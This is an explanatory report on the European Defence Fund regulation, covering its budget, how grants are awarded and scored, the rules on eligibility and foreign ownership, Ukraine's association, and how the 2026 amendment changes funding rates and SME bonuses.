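# The European Defence Fund Regulation (EU) 2021/697: structure, budget and eligibility rules

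## What the Fund is, how its budget is divided and how a grant is awarded

The European Defence Fund (EDF) is a European Union programme that pays companies, research institutes and universities in different countries to develop military technology together. The European Parliament and Council set it up in *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021) for the years 2021 to 2027, the period of the EU's long-term budget. The Fund supports research and development, such as work on radar technology or a prototype armoured vehicle. Governments that want the finished equipment must buy it with their own money.

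The regulation calls every funded project an "action", which contains one or more activities. A research action mainly seeks new knowledge through applied research and, where necessary, fundamental research, focusing exclusively on defence applications. A development action mainly designs, prototypes, tests or certifies new or upgraded defence products and technologies, "excluding the production or use of weapons". To steer development towards later purchases, the regulation requires a consortium seeking money for a prototype or tests to provide documents from national authorities showing that at least two states intend to buy the product or use the technology in a coordinated way.

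The Fund's legal basis is in the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 173 allows the EU to support the competitiveness of its industry, and Articles 182, 183 and 188 cover its research programmes. This explains why the general objective in the regulation reads like industrial policy. The Fund is meant to make the European defence industry more competitive, efficient and innovative, and so contribute to the EU's "strategic autonomy".

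Two smaller programmes preceded the Fund. The Preparatory Action on Defence Research (PADR) provided €90 million for research, and the European Defence Industrial Development Programme (EDIDP) provided €500 million for development. Both figures come from Clapp (2025), in *The interim evaluation of the European Defence Fund*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service.

The legislators have since amended the regulation three times. Regulation (EU) 2024/795 of 29 February 2024 raised the budget, at least nominally. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (2025) of 19 December 2025, the "2025 amendment", opened the Fund to Ukraine and rewrote the article on disruptive technologies. Regulation (EU) 2026/2382 of 21 October 2026, the "2026 amendment", changes the award criteria, the funding rates and the support for small firms. It began as part of a June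 2025 Commission package to cut red tape in defence. Negotiators settled its wording on 19 May 2026, in a compromise text attached to the Council of the EU's *Offer letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026), and it appeared in the Official Journal on 3 November.

### €9.453 billion in the law, €7.3 billion in practice

The Commission originally asked for €13 billion for the Fund. At adoption, Article 4 set the budget at €7.953 billion in current prices, with €2.651 billion for research actions and €5.302 billion for development actions, according to the European Parliament's *European Defence Fund 2021–2027*. Regulation 2024/795 later added €1.5 billion, so Article 4 now provides €9.453 billion, still split exactly one third to research (€3.151 billion) and two thirds to development (€6.302 billion).

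The same regulation earmarked €1.5 billion of the total for the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform (STEP), which directs money from existing EU programmes to digital, clean and biological technologies. Another rule reserves 4 to 8 % of the budget for disruptive technologies. The Commission may also move up to 20 % of the research budget to development, or of the development budget to research, to respond to unforeseen situations or new needs. That is at most about €630 million from research or €1.26 billion from development.

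The Commission, however, no longer uses the figure in Article 4. Its web page *The European Defence Fund in detail*, which covers events up to March 2026, gives the budget as "nearly €7.3 billion", which is more than €2 billion below the Article 4 figure.

A footnote in the European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the European Defence Fund* (2025) accounts for it. The EU took money out of the Fund to help pay for four other programmes:

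- €400 million for IRIS², a secure satellite communications network
- €260 million for the Act in Support of Ammunition Production (ASAP), which had €500 million in all by the figures of the Council of the EU
- €10 million for EDIRPA, which supports joint purchases of defence equipment
- €1.5 billion for the European Defence Industry Programme (EDIP), then still a proposal and since adopted as Regulation (EU) 2025/2643

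Starting from the original envelope, in billions of euros:

$$7.953 + 1.5 - 0.4 - 0.26 - 0.01 - 1.5 = 7.283$$

The figures therefore add up. The 2024 increase provided no extra money for the Fund's own projects because, as Clapp explains, the additional €1.5 billion was earmarked for EDIP from the start. This top-up and the largest deduction cancel out, and the resulting budget is about 8% smaller than the one the legislators adopted in 2021.

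Article 4 still gives the original totals. The 2026 amendment leaves them unchanged and only adds a paragraph that lets the Commission spread a multi-year commitment over annual instalments. The footnote does not give the dates of the transfers or the amounts taken from research and from development. The Commission's web page lists the new total beside the old division of €2.7 billion and €5.3 billion, which adds up to €8 billion. One third and two thirds of the reduced budget would be roughly €2.43 billion and €4.86 billion, but this is not an official split.

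The STEP earmark remains in Article 4, although the money added with it is no longer in the Fund's budget. The European Commission still expects the Fund to provide at least €1.5 billion for STEP technologies between 2024 and 2027, presumably because it counts ordinary calls towards the target.

### Where the money has gone so far

The Commission's first five work programmes, for 2021 to 2025, came to €5.36 billion. The 2025 programme accounts for €1.065 billion of this, according to *European Defence Fund*, a notice from Portugal's state-owned defence company, idD Portugal. The 2026 programme adds €1 billion. The Commission now puts its total commitments at almost €6.5 billion. If that includes the 2026 programme, as it seems to, about €0.8 billion is left for 2027.

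Ground combat had the largest share of the first five programmes (€572 million), followed by air combat (€546 million), space (€488 million), naval combat (€487 million) and "information superiority" (€458 million), which covers intelligence, surveillance and command systems. The European Commission reports that the split has stayed close to one third for research and two thirds for development. Its evaluation gives yearly figures for research only as estimated payments (€168 million in 2023, €270 million in 2024 and €300 million in 2025), so they cannot be used as figures for yearly commitments.

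The table below shows the awards from the 2021 to 2025 calls. The sums and project numbers for 2021 to 2024 come mainly from Clapp, and those for 2025 come from the European Commission's *EDF 2025 call results*. The numbers of proposals in 2021 and 2024 come from the Commission's *The European Defence Fund* (2025), the short report that accompanies the interim evaluation. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the evaluation's totals for the first three years (514 proposals, 162 projects) and the growth rates in the short report.

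| Calls of | Proposals | Projects selected | Share selected | EU funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 140 | 61 | 44 % | €1.2 billion |
| 2022 | about 135 | 41 | about 30 % | €832 million |
| 2023 | about 240 | about 60 | about 25 % | €1 billion |
| 2024 | nearly 300 | 62 | about 21 % | €910 million |
| 2025 | 410 | 57 | 14 % | €1 billion |

The Commission's headline success rate is 32 %. This is a fair average for the first three years but a poor guide for anyone applying now, because the number of proposals has almost tripled since 2021 while the yearly budget has hardly changed.

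### From work programme to signed grant

Each grant begins with a work programme, in which the Commission sets the topics, budgets and conditions for its calls. National governments propose many more topics than the budget can cover. The Commission narrows them to around 30 a year with a programme committee of member-state representatives, in which Norway also takes part. The European Defence Agency (EDA), through which member states cooperate on military equipment, attends as an observer, and the EU's diplomatic service assists. They assess topics mainly against the Capability Development Plan, the member states' agreed list of military priorities, but can also consider NATO's priorities.

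The committee then gives its opinion on the draft. Under the usual EU procedure, the Commission can often go ahead when a committee fails to reach an opinion, but for the Fund it cannot. Governments that oppose a work programme can therefore block it by preventing a qualified majority in favour.

Calls for proposals follow within weeks. Applicants had a little over five months to prepare a proposal in 2021 and eight and a half months in 2025. They need this time partly because national authorities must sign several of the supporting declarations. The Commission can also award money without a call in "duly substantiated and exceptional circumstances". The interim evaluation lists one such award under the Fund, €80 million for HYDIS², a study of an interceptor against hypersonic missiles. The 2026 amendment loosens this rule somewhat by referring to the whole list of exceptions in the EU's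 Financial Regulation, where the old text allowed only one.

Proposals arrive encrypted. Commission staff check whether they are admissible and eligible (10 % failed in 2023, down from 15 % in 2021), and independent experts help to assess them. The experts need a security clearance, their names are not published, and they may not evaluate a proposal whose coordinator comes from their own country. It is hard to find enough of them. The Commission had only 223 experts, on 380 contracts, for the calls of 2021 to 2023, and project officers complained that the clearance rule excludes useful candidates such as former defence staff who now work freelance. The Commission also screens proposals for ethical problems. It screened 142 from those three years and sent six to a full ethics assessment.

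The list of winners then goes back to the programme committee, which votes under the same rule before the Commission adopts the award decision. Governments therefore have a say in the kinds of projects sought and in who receives the money.

Even then the winners have no contract. During "grant agreement preparation" the Commission checks who owns and controls each participant, the states concerned settle how the project will handle classified information, and the partners in development projects try to line up the rest of their financing. This is where the procedure gets stuck, as the European Commission's own figures show:

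| Calls of | Days from deadline to result | Days from result to signature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 223 | 147 | 370 |
| 2022 | 211 | 175 | 386 |
| 2023 | 176 | 213 | 389 |

Evaluation has become faster, which the Commission presents as one of its successes, but delays at the later stage cancelled out the whole gain. A consortium in the 2023 round waited roughly 20 months from the publication of the work programme to the signing of its grant. That is a long time in a field where, as the Commission observes, Ukrainian developers get constant feedback from the battlefield.

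Once a project is running, the Commission usually manages it directly. It delegated the management of 29 of the first 162 projects to the EDA or to OCCAR, an organisation through which several European states run joint armament programmes. The 2021 text did not allow the Commission to delegate selection and award. The 2026 amendment deletes the sentence containing that restriction and leaves the conditions to be set in the work programme.

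### How proposals are scored, before and after 2026

The 2021 regulation listed six criteria for all proposals and two more for development actions. Stakeholders found them complex and slow to apply, and some member states wanted to merge a few. The 2026 amendment keeps two criteria for every proposal and makes the rest optional, but the work programme must include at least one of the optional criteria for each call.

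| Criterion | 2021 rules | 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Excellence: significant advantages over existing defence products or technologies | Always | Always |
| Quality and efficiency of carrying out the action | Always | Always |
| Innovation: ground-breaking or novel approaches | Always | By call |
| Competitiveness: new markets and faster company growth | Always | By call |
| Less dependence on non-EU sources, security of supply | Always | By call |
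| Cross-border cooperation, especially with smaller firms | Always | By call |
| Efficiency over the product's life cycle | Development only | By call |
| Integration of the industry, for instance through joint use or ownership | Development only | By call |
| Needs of the states most exposed to conventional military threats | None | By call |

The work programme must also set out any weights and minimum scores and, where relevant, a rule for ties. Under the preamble to the amendment, experts would consider every proposal's innovative potential, but the article itself makes innovation optional. How much this difference matters will depend on how broadly the Commission interprets "excellence".

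The change to the cooperation criterion may be the most useful, though it looks small. Under the old version, evaluators rewarded the creation of *new* cross-border cooperation and gave the criterion double weight. Large defence companies told the Commission that they had built oversized consortia partly to score well on it. Some projects have more than 50 partners, and where the grant is modest, much of it goes on coordination. The new version drops "new", and evaluators assess whether small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs, with fewer than 250 staff) and mid-caps (larger firms with at most 3,000) bring "substantial added-value". The European Commission points out that the old rules never required such large consortia, because direct subcontractors also counted towards the score.

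The amendment also permits multiannual work programmes, where the regulation had required annual ones. Industry had asked for more predictability, and a research project that needs a follow-up call two years later would benefit. Under the agreed text, the amendment took effect 20 days after publication, on 23 November 2026, and only its provisions on funding rates and on tests in Ukraine apply retroactively from 1 January 2025. The Commission had already adopted the 2026 work programme in December 2025, so in practice the new criteria apply to little beyond the 2027 calls.

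### What the interim evaluation found

The regulation required the Commission to evaluate the Fund halfway through, and the resulting evaluation, from June 2025, is favourable. The first three rounds of calls involved 1,366 different participants from Norway and every member state except Malta. The average project had 19 participants from eight countries, well above the legal minimum for most projects of three participants from three countries. SMEs made up 43 % of participants and received about 20 % of the money.

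The best evidence that the Fund has had an effect is the increase in spending on joint research. European collaborative spending on defence research and technology was around €250 million in 2022, and the European Commission estimates about €580 million for 2025, with the Fund supplying more than half. In 15 member states, awards from the first year's calls equalled or exceeded what the national government spent on defence research and development. In several of these countries, this reflects a small national budget as much as the Fund's contribution. The Fund's yearly average of €1.14 billion is about 11% of all defence research and development spending in the EU, and Clapp cites an expert at the Fondation Robert Schuman who considers that the EU "remains a secondary player".

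The evaluation could not establish whether the spending produces better equipment. None of the Fund's projects had finished, the legislators had set neither baselines nor targets for the indicators, and much of the evidence consists of opinions from firms and ministries that benefit from the programme. The Commission expects more than 50 prototypes. It also cites a model by its Joint Research Centre in which the Fund adds up to €2.95 billion, or 0.025 %, to the EU's GDP in 2030. Most of the actual successes it can cite, such as unmanned ground vehicles in use in Ukraine, come from the forerunner programmes.

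The evaluation's "cost efficiency" figure of 90 % deserves even less weight. The Commission subtracts €322 million in running costs from €3.1 billion in funding, but €257 million of those costs is a guess that assumes applicants spent €500,000 on each proposal. According to the evaluation itself, that amount suits large projects, and most proposals were for small ones.

Its criticisms are more specific and easier to trust. Several years after starting, some projects still lacked co-financing, the part of a development project's costs that governments or the partners must cover. Slow national licensing for moving defence goods and data between member states delayed some projects by 10 to 18 months. The rules also require a ministry's letter of intent to buy the result, but the letter is not binding.

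### After 2027

The Fund expires on 31 December 2027. Projects still under way then can continue because the regulation allows the EU to budget for them in later years. The Commission must deliver a final evaluation by the end of 2031.

The Commission wants to merge defence research into a much larger European Competitiveness Fund under the next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. It sent the proposal to the Council on 16 July 2025, together with its *Impact Assessment Report on the European Competitiveness Fund* (2025). The new fund would repeal Regulation 2021/697 along with several civilian programmes and, according to the European Policy Centre's *EDF 2.0*, would be worth €410 billion. Clapp gives €131 billion as the proposed amount for defence, security and space together, five times the present level, but this total does not show how much would go to joint research and development.

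The member states were still working on the text in spring 2026. The Council's presidency circulated a new version of the defence chapter, *Revised Presidency text on Chapter VII section 2 (Defence)* (Council of the EU, 2026), for a working-party meeting on 4 May. The present regulation will be repealed only if the Council and Parliament agree on the whole fund, of which defence is one chapter.

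## Who may take part, and the rules on foreign control

Before the Commission signs a grant, it checks who owns and controls each winner. Article 9 of the regulation sets three tests for this check. A participant must be legally established in the EU or in an associated country, meaning a non-EU country whose firms take part on the same footing as those of member states. Its executive management must be there too, along with the buildings, equipment and other resources it uses for the project, for as long as the project runs. It must not be controlled by a non-associated third country (any country that is neither an EU member nor associated) or by an entity from one.

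It is usually harder to establish who controls a firm than where it has its registered office and laboratories. The Regulation defines control as the ability to exercise "a decisive influence" on a legal entity, directly or through intermediate entities, and sets no shareholding threshold. An owner with 40 % of the shares and a veto over strategy may therefore have control, even if it owns them through a Luxembourg holding company. An owner registered in the EU still counts as an entity of a non-associated country if its executive management is in that country.

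All recipients, the firms and institutes that sign the funding agreement, must pass these tests. So must any subcontractor that has a contract directly with a recipient, receives at least 10 % of the project's eligible costs (the costs that the Fund may share), or may need access to classified information. Other subcontractors are exempt. For example, in a project with €40 million of eligible costs, a lens maker two tiers down the supply chain that receives €3 million and needs no classified information is exempt, whoever owns it.

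### Guarantees: a worked example

A firm that fails only the control test may still take part if the Commission receives guarantees about its conduct. The state where the firm is established must approve these guarantees under its own procedures.

A hypothetical firm in Jena, Germany, makes infrared sensors and wants to join a consortium that is developing a missile-warning system. A company in Ohio owns all of the firm through a Dutch holding company.

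The firm's registered office is in Germany, so it meets the establishment requirement. Its managers and engineers work in Jena, so it also meets the location requirement, except that it calibrates its sensors in a vacuum chamber at its parent's plant in Ohio. It may keep using the chamber if this does not harm the EU's security and defence interests, but the Fund will not pay for the chamber. The firm fails the control test because its parent exercises influence over it through the Dutch company, so it needs guarantees from the German government.

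These must give assurance that the firm's participation would not run against the security and defence interests of the EU and its members, or against the Fund's objectives. The regulation also names three specific matters that they have to cover:

| What the guarantees must secure | What this could mean in Jena |
|---|---|
| The owner does not use its control to hold back the work or to restrict the facilities, intellectual property and know-how it needs | The parent cannot move the sensor engineers to another job halfway through, or withdraw a design the project relies on |
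| No non-associated country or entity gets access to sensitive information, and staff have national security clearance where appropriate | Project files sit on a server that nobody in Ohio can open |
| The firm keeps ownership of the results during and after the project, free of outside control, and they do not leave the EU and associated countries without the host state's approval | The parent cannot take over the new patents, and its laboratory needs Germany's consent even to read the designs |

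If Germany considers it appropriate, the guarantees can also give its government special rights in the control of the firm, such as a veto over certain board decisions.

The Commission then considers whether the firm is eligible and informs the programme committee of every firm it accepts by this route. If the parent sells the firm while the project is running, the firm must report the change, and the Commission checks its eligibility again. Moving the firm's management from Jena to Ohio would be more serious, because guarantees can make up for foreign control, but Article 9 has no similar exception for a firm whose executive management is abroad.

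The Fund's official indicators count participants by size, type and country of establishment. They do not identify such firms separately, so the Jena firm is counted as German. The regulation required the interim evaluation to give the recipients' countries of origin, but did not require it to give the nationality of their owners or the number of guarantees.

### Firms with no establishment in the EU

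If the Ohio company had no European subsidiary, it could not become a recipient, or a subcontractor of the kinds that Article 9 covers, even with a guarantee, because the exception applies only to firms established in the EU or an associated country.

It could still cooperate with the consortium, for instance by making its vacuum chamber available. The consortium would have to prevent unauthorised access to classified information and avoid putting its supply of critical inputs at risk. The costs of such cooperation are normally not eligible, so the consortium would also have to fund them from other sources.

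A similar rule covers facilities that a recipient owns abroad, with the added condition that the recipient may use them only where no competitive substitute is readily available in the EU or an associated country. Again, the Fund does not contribute to the costs.

### Associated countries, and Ukraine's slow entry

Until December 2025 the only associated countries were Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, the members of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) that also belong to the European Economic Area (EEA). Switzerland is in EFTA but not in the EEA, so a Swiss firm has the same status under the Fund as an American one.

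The 2025 amendment added Ukraine. In its preamble, the European Parliament and Council cited Ukraine's status as a candidate for EU membership. They also saw a benefit to the EU, because Ukraine's arms industry has greatly expanded its research and development since the full-scale Russian invasion, and closer cooperation would give EU firms access to what it has learned.

After the amendment, Ukraine and the EU still had to conclude an agreement before Ukraine could take part. Ukraine's defence minister and the EU's defence commissioner signed one in Kyiv in July 2026, according to BlackSeaNews' *Україна і ЄС підписали угоди про фінансування ОПК*. The Ukrainian parliament ratified it on 16 September, according to Europa Press' *Ucrania.- El Parlamento ucraniano ratifica la adhesión de Kiev al Fondo Europeo* (2026). President Zelensky had signed the ratification law by 2 October, according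 to *Украина присоединяется к Европейскому оборонному фонду* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site Центр журналистских расследований.

Even then the agreement had not taken effect, though the Commission described its entry into force as "imminent" the same day, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Defence Fund sees record project proposals under 2026 funding calls* (2026). The Commission still allowed Ukrainian applicants into the 2026 calls, which drew a record 612 proposals, 49 % more than the year before. It expects to announce the results by March 2027, and grants are signed after that, so the agreement had several months to take effect before a Ukrainian winner would need it.

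The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, in *Ukrainian defence companies to gain access to EU programmes*, emphasised that association gives its state-owned and private manufacturers access to grants. Association also allows a Ukrainian firm to count towards the minimum size of a consortium, and the Ukrainian government to be one of the two states that must intend to buy a product before the Fund supports a prototype. A Ukrainian-owned firm in Poland no longer needs guarantees from the Polish government, and the Ukrainian government can approve guarantees for foreign-owned firms in Ukraine. Access to EU classified information is separate and depends mainly on a security agreement between the EU and the country concerned.

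### Why tests in Ukraine have their own rule

The 2026 amendment makes the costs of testing in Ukraine eligible. Horizon Europe Ukraine, a Ukrainian portal for EU research funding, notes in *A new stage of integration* that association already allows all project activities, including tests and trials, to take place there. This change therefore looks redundant.

Timing seems to explain much of this. The Commission proposed the change in June 2025, when the regulation did not yet allow Ukraine to become an associated country. Its draft covered testing anywhere outside the EU and associated countries, and the Council narrowed this to Ukraine, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Defence industry*. The rule also applies from 1 January 2025, well before the association agreement, so consortia can claim for tests they could previously carry out only at their own expense.

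The legislators justify paying by arguing that Ukraine offers quick results, round-the-clock testing and "realistic operational conditions", which firms cannot readily find in the EU. This wording comes from the final preamble, which the Norwegian EU law site Europalov reproduces in *Forsvarsberedskap og tilrettelegging av forsvarsinvesteringer knyttet til farlige stoffer (Omnibus V)* (2026). The Commission's draft referred more bluntly to testing "on the battlefield", but the negotiators removed those words.

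The agreed article in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) covers costs only when a recipient or subcontractor works with an entity that is established in Ukraine, or that Ukraine or a Ukrainian entity controls, "for the sole purpose" of using its facilities and resources for tests. The costs must also benefit the funded project and be necessary for strengthening the EU's own defence industry. A Latvian drone maker could therefore claim the fee for a Ukrainian test range, but it could not use this rule to pay Ukrainian engineers to redesign the airframe. The association agreement would, however, let those engineers' employer join the consortium as a recipient.

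### Three entities from three countries

The consortium must also include at least three eligible entities from at least three different EU member states or associated countries. At least three of these entities, from at least two of those countries, must be independent of one another, meaning that none controls another and no single entity controls any two of them.

For example, a consortium made up of a French manufacturer, its Belgian subsidiary, a French university and an Estonian software company would meet both the three-country and the two-country requirements. Its members come from France, Belgium and Estonia, and the subsidiary counts for Belgium even though the manufacturer controls it. The manufacturer, the university and the software company are independent of one another and come from two countries, France and Estonia.

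Without the university, the consortium still has three members from three countries, but the manufacturer controls one of the other two. The proposal fails because only two independent participants remain. Adding a Belgian subcontractor would not change this, because subcontractors are not members of the consortium.

The independence rule applies throughout the project. If the French manufacturer bought the Estonian company in the second year, the original consortium of four would no longer meet the rule. Most consortia are far larger than the minimum and could still meet it after such a takeover, but a group of three or four could not. The consortium rule does not apply to feasibility studies or projects on disruptive technologies.

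### Foreign restrictions on results

A project can meet all these conditions and still produce something that a foreign government controls. US export law, for example, can require US government approval before an owner transfers equipment with certain American components to another country. The regulation therefore bars non-associated countries and their entities from directly or indirectly controlling or restricting a project's results, including by limiting technology transfer.

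For the firm in Jena, this may be a bigger obstacle than the guarantees. Its parent can promise not to interfere but cannot waive a US licensing requirement. If the new sensor depended on a component with such a restriction, the consortium would probably have to design the sensor without it.

The rule is less strict for projects that upgrade an existing product. A foreign restriction on the information behind that product rules out funding only if it would make the project impossible to carry out.

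Recipients own the results of their grant-funded projects. Before transferring ownership to a non-associated country or entity, a recipient must notify the Commission. For research results, this duty also covers exclusive licences. If the transfer goes against the EU's security and defence interests or the Fund's objectives, the recipient must repay the Fund's support. These provisions do not empower the Commission to forbid the transfer.

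The original duty had no time limit. For development actions, the 2026 amendment limits it to transfers within three years of the final payment. If the Commission made that payment in June 2030, a Swedish firm would have to notify it of the sale of a radar design to a Canadian buyer in May 2033, but not of a sale that July. The duty to repay has the same limit. The amendment changes nothing for research actions. The Jena firm would remain under stricter terms for both types of action, because its guarantees must keep ownership of the results with the firm after the project, with no end date.

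National governments still decide on exports of finished equipment, which these rules do not govern. The amendment adds that governments should "endeavour" to use general licences and avoid disproportionate conditions when defence goods move between member states. This provision is a response to licensing delays that have held up some projects.

### Too closed, or too open?

Article 9 has no separate category for allies. The United States, Britain, Canada and Turkey are NATO allies of most EU members, yet a British owner triggers the same procedure as a Chinese one. If the best guidance unit for a missile comes from a firm in Britain, a consortium may be able to use it but cannot charge the Fund for the cooperation, which gives the consortium a reason to choose a weaker European unit or spend years developing its own.

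The rules on foreign control also cover companies from allied countries such as the United Kingdom, because the Fund is an industrial programme and strategic autonomy is among its stated aims. Even a friendly government can refuse an export licence when its interests differ from the buyer's. Allied companies with plants in the EU can still take part by providing guarantees. The host government decides whether to approve the guarantees, and it can treat a British owner very differently from a Chinese one.

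This defence is reasonable for the rules on ownership but weaker for those on test facilities. In Ukraine's case, the legislators accepted that the EU should pay for tests abroad when firms cannot readily find the same conditions at home. A British or Canadian test range could offer such conditions for some systems. The Commission's original draft left open the possibility of funding tests there, but the final rule does not.

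The rules can also be criticised as too permissive. The state that approves the guarantees also benefits from the factory, the jobs and the tax revenue, so it has a reason to approve them. The regulation specifies what the guarantees must achieve, but leaves the procedure to each government and does not set a common standard of proof. A parent company that appoints the managers and decides their pay will keep some influence over them whatever the guarantees provide. Foreign-owned suppliers below the 10 % threshold may face no check.

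However, the Commission must also accept a firm that its host state has approved, and the programme committee votes on the award, so other governments can object before any money is paid. The ban on foreign restrictions over results applies to suppliers of any size. A complete ban on foreign-owned firms would also exclude engineers and production lines already in Europe, which would fit poorly with a programme meant to strengthen European industry.

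These safeguards are strongest before and during a project. Once the Commission has made its last payment, it has little left to withhold. If an American company then buys a European recipient, the same legal entity still owns the results, so the duty to notify a "transfer of ownership" may not apply. National rules on foreign takeovers may cover the purchase, but the Fund's own protection in such cases is weak, and the three-year limit weakens it further for development projects.

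## What share of a project's costs the Fund pays

The Fund may pay all the costs of research and design. For a prototype, the rate starts at 20 %, and the consortium's partners or their governments must pay the rest.

These funding rates apply only to eligible costs, so even when a project is funded at 100 %, its participants can still have other costs to pay themselves, such as the fee for a test range in Britain. The rates are also maximums, so the Fund may pay less.

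### The base rates

Every action must include at least one of the nine kinds of activity in Article 10(3). The older rates in the table come from EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the consolidated law before the 2026 changes. The newer rates come from the compromise text the Council of the European Union published in June 2026.

| Activity | Before the 2026 amendment | After |
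|---|---|---|
| (a) Creating or improving knowledge, products and technologies | 100 % | 100 % |
| (b) Improving interoperability, resilience or security of supply | 100 % | 100 % |
| (c) Studies, such as feasibility studies | 100 % | 100 % |
| (d) Design, including technical specifications and partial tests to reduce risk | 100 % | 100 % |
| (e) System prototypes | 20 % | 20 % |
| (f) Testing | 80 % | 100 % |
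| (g) Qualification: proving that a design meets its requirements | 80 % | 100 % |
| (h) Certification: a national authority confirms that the product complies with the regulations | 80 % | 100 % |
| (i) Technologies that make defence products more efficient over their life cycle | 100 % | 100 % |

Article 13 originally had two exceptions to the general ceiling of 100 %, one for prototypes and one for testing, qualification and certification. The amendment removes the second.

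The funding rate depends on the activity, so one project can have several rates. Suppose a consortium spends €10 million on design, €30 million on a prototype and €10 million on testing. Before any bonuses, the Fund could pay €24 million under the old rules: €10 million for design, €6 million for the prototype and €8 million for testing. Under the new rules it can pay €26 million, because testing is fully covered. The remaining €24 million, all of it for the prototype, is not covered.

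The distinction between design and prototyping affects how much the Fund pays. The regulation defines a system prototype as a model that can demonstrate performance "in an operational environment", while partial tests in an industrial or representative environment count as design. If a consortium can properly classify €1 million of work as design rather than prototyping, the Fund may pay all of it instead of €200,000.

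Since December 2025, member states have had another way to raise the prototype rate. A state can ask the Commission to move money to the Fund from EU programmes they manage together, such as regional funds. According to EUR-Lex, that money may cover up to 100 % of a prototype's eligible costs, but the Commission must spend it for that state's benefit. If the Commission has not committed the money by 30 September 2027, the state can ask for its return to the original programme. A project may also combine the Fund's support with a grant from another EU programme if the two do not pay for the same costs.

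### What a development project must prove

Development actions must meet further conditions in Article 21, which the 2026 amendment leaves unchanged. The consortium must show how it will pay the costs the Fund does not cover, for instance with national contributions or the companies' own money.

Design work must be based on military requirements agreed by at least two member states or associated countries. For prototypes, testing, qualification and certification, the consortium also needs documents from at least two states that intend to buy or use the result. Work at these stages must follow common technical specifications agreed by the states that co-finance it or plan to buy or use the result together. A requirement might be that an aircraft can detect a missile from any direction, while a specification would set the sensor's range, weight and power supply. Feasibility studies do not need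 agreed requirements or specifications.

If the Fund pays for an entire test campaign, the consortium has no remaining costs to cover, but it still needs the national documents. A government's financial contribution is better evidence of demand than a non-binding letter of intent. This is a good argument for a low prototype funding rate, because a government that has paid for part of a prototype has more reason to go on to buy the product.

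The interim evaluation found that national funding can arrive late. This may be one reason consortia wait longer for a signed grant, but the evaluation's figures do not separate the effect of late funding from that of the other causes.

The Commission does little to check whether every partner can afford its part of the project. Under the 2021 rules, it checked the coordinator's finances when a consortium asked for at least €500,000. The rules also provided for checking all applicants in case of doubt. The agreed amendment requires a check on the coordinator whatever the amount requested, and drops the provision for checking the other applicants. This spares small firms some paperwork, but leaves the consortium's own evidence as the main safeguard against a partner running out of money.

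### How the bonuses work

Development actions can earn a higher rate through the partners they choose or the framework they work in. Research actions cannot.

| Bonus | Condition | Points before 2026 | Points after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint programmes | The action belongs to a recognised framework | 10, for PESCO only | 10, for PESCO or a European armament programme structure |
| SMEs in the same countries as larger recipients | All SMEs together hold at least 10 % of the activity's eligible costs | 1 for each 1 % of costs, at most 5 | 1 for each 1 % of costs, at most 10 |
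| SMEs in other countries | All SMEs together hold at least 10 % of the activity's eligible costs | 2 for each 1 % of costs | 2 for each 1 % of costs |
| Mid-caps | Mid-caps hold at least 15 % of the activity's eligible costs | 10 | 10 |
| Limit on all bonuses together | | 35 | 35 |

Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO) is a framework in which participating EU states run joint defence projects. The new alternative is a Structure for European Armament Programme (SEAP), a ready-made legal framework that the European Commission designed for states that want to manage armament programmes together. The Commission's draft amendment did not change the PESCO bonus. The European Parliament's *Defence readiness and facilitating defence investments and conditions for defence industry* reports that Parliament's committees asked to extend the bonus to SEAP projects, and Agence Europe's *European Parliament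 and EU Council agree on simplification of European Defence Fund* reports that the negotiators accepted this.

A small firm can count towards the SME bonus as a recipient, a subcontractor or another company in the supply chain. A large manufacturer can therefore earn the bonus by buying parts from small suppliers without bringing them into the consortium. The bonus raises the funding rate for the whole activity, so the manufacturer benefits too.

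Under the 2021 rules, a "larger recipient" is any recipient that is not an SME. One version in the negotiating texts for the amendment also excludes mid-caps from this definition. Under that version, if the only non-SME recipient in Finland were a mid-cap, Finnish SMEs would earn two points instead of one for each 1 % of costs. A consortium in this position would need to check the published article before calculating its rate.

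### A €50 million prototype

Suppose a PESCO project includes a prototype with €50 million of eligible costs, and its large companies are in Germany and Italy. German and Italian SMEs receive €4 million of the work (8 %), and SMEs in Estonia and Portugal receive €3 million (6 %). The SMEs' combined share of 14 % is enough for the SME bonus.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate for a prototype | 20 | 20 |
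| PESCO | 10 | 10 |
| German and Italian SMEs | 5 | 8 |
| Estonian and Portuguese SMEs | 12 | 12 |
| **Funding rate** | **47 %** | **50 %** |
| The Fund pays up to | €23.5 million | €25 million |
| Others must pay at least | €26.5 million | €25 million |

The amendment is worth €1.5 million to this consortium. If the large companies also gave 15 % of the work to mid-caps, while the SMEs kept their shares, the bonuses would come to 37 points under the old rules and 40 under the new ones. Both totals exceed the 35-point limit, so the rate would be 55 % and the Fund would pay up to €27.5 million with or without the higher SME limit.

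The bonus for SMEs in other countries is generous. If the original consortium, without the mid-caps, moved another €1 million of work from a German manufacturer to a Portuguese SME, the SME share of costs would rise by 2 percentage points and the funding rate by 4. The Fund would then pay €2 million more, twice the value of the work that moved. The bonus stops growing when the consortium reaches the overall limit. A PESCO prototype reaches it once SMEs in other countries hold 12.5 % of the costs, even with no local SMEs or mid-caps.

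Just below a threshold, a small change in the budget can be worth millions of euros. Raising the mid-cap share from 14.9 % to 15 % earns this prototype a €5 million bonus. The new SME bonus has a similar threshold for a consortium whose SMEs are all in the same countries as its large companies. It adds 10 percentage points once SMEs account for 10 % of costs, and nothing below that. The old maximum for these SMEs was 5 points.

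The higher limit makes local suppliers more valuable. Under the old rules, once local SMEs had earned 5 points, only SMEs in other countries could add more. SMEs in other countries still earn twice as much per euro, but a large company now has less reason to look beyond its existing suppliers, which is odd for a programme meant to widen cross-border cooperation.

### Why full funding for testing changes less than it seems

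A consortium could already have 100 % of its testing costs covered through bonuses. The old base rate was 80 %, and allocating 10 % of the costs to SMEs in other countries added the remaining 20 points. A PESCO project that allocated 15 % of its costs to mid-caps also reached 100 %.

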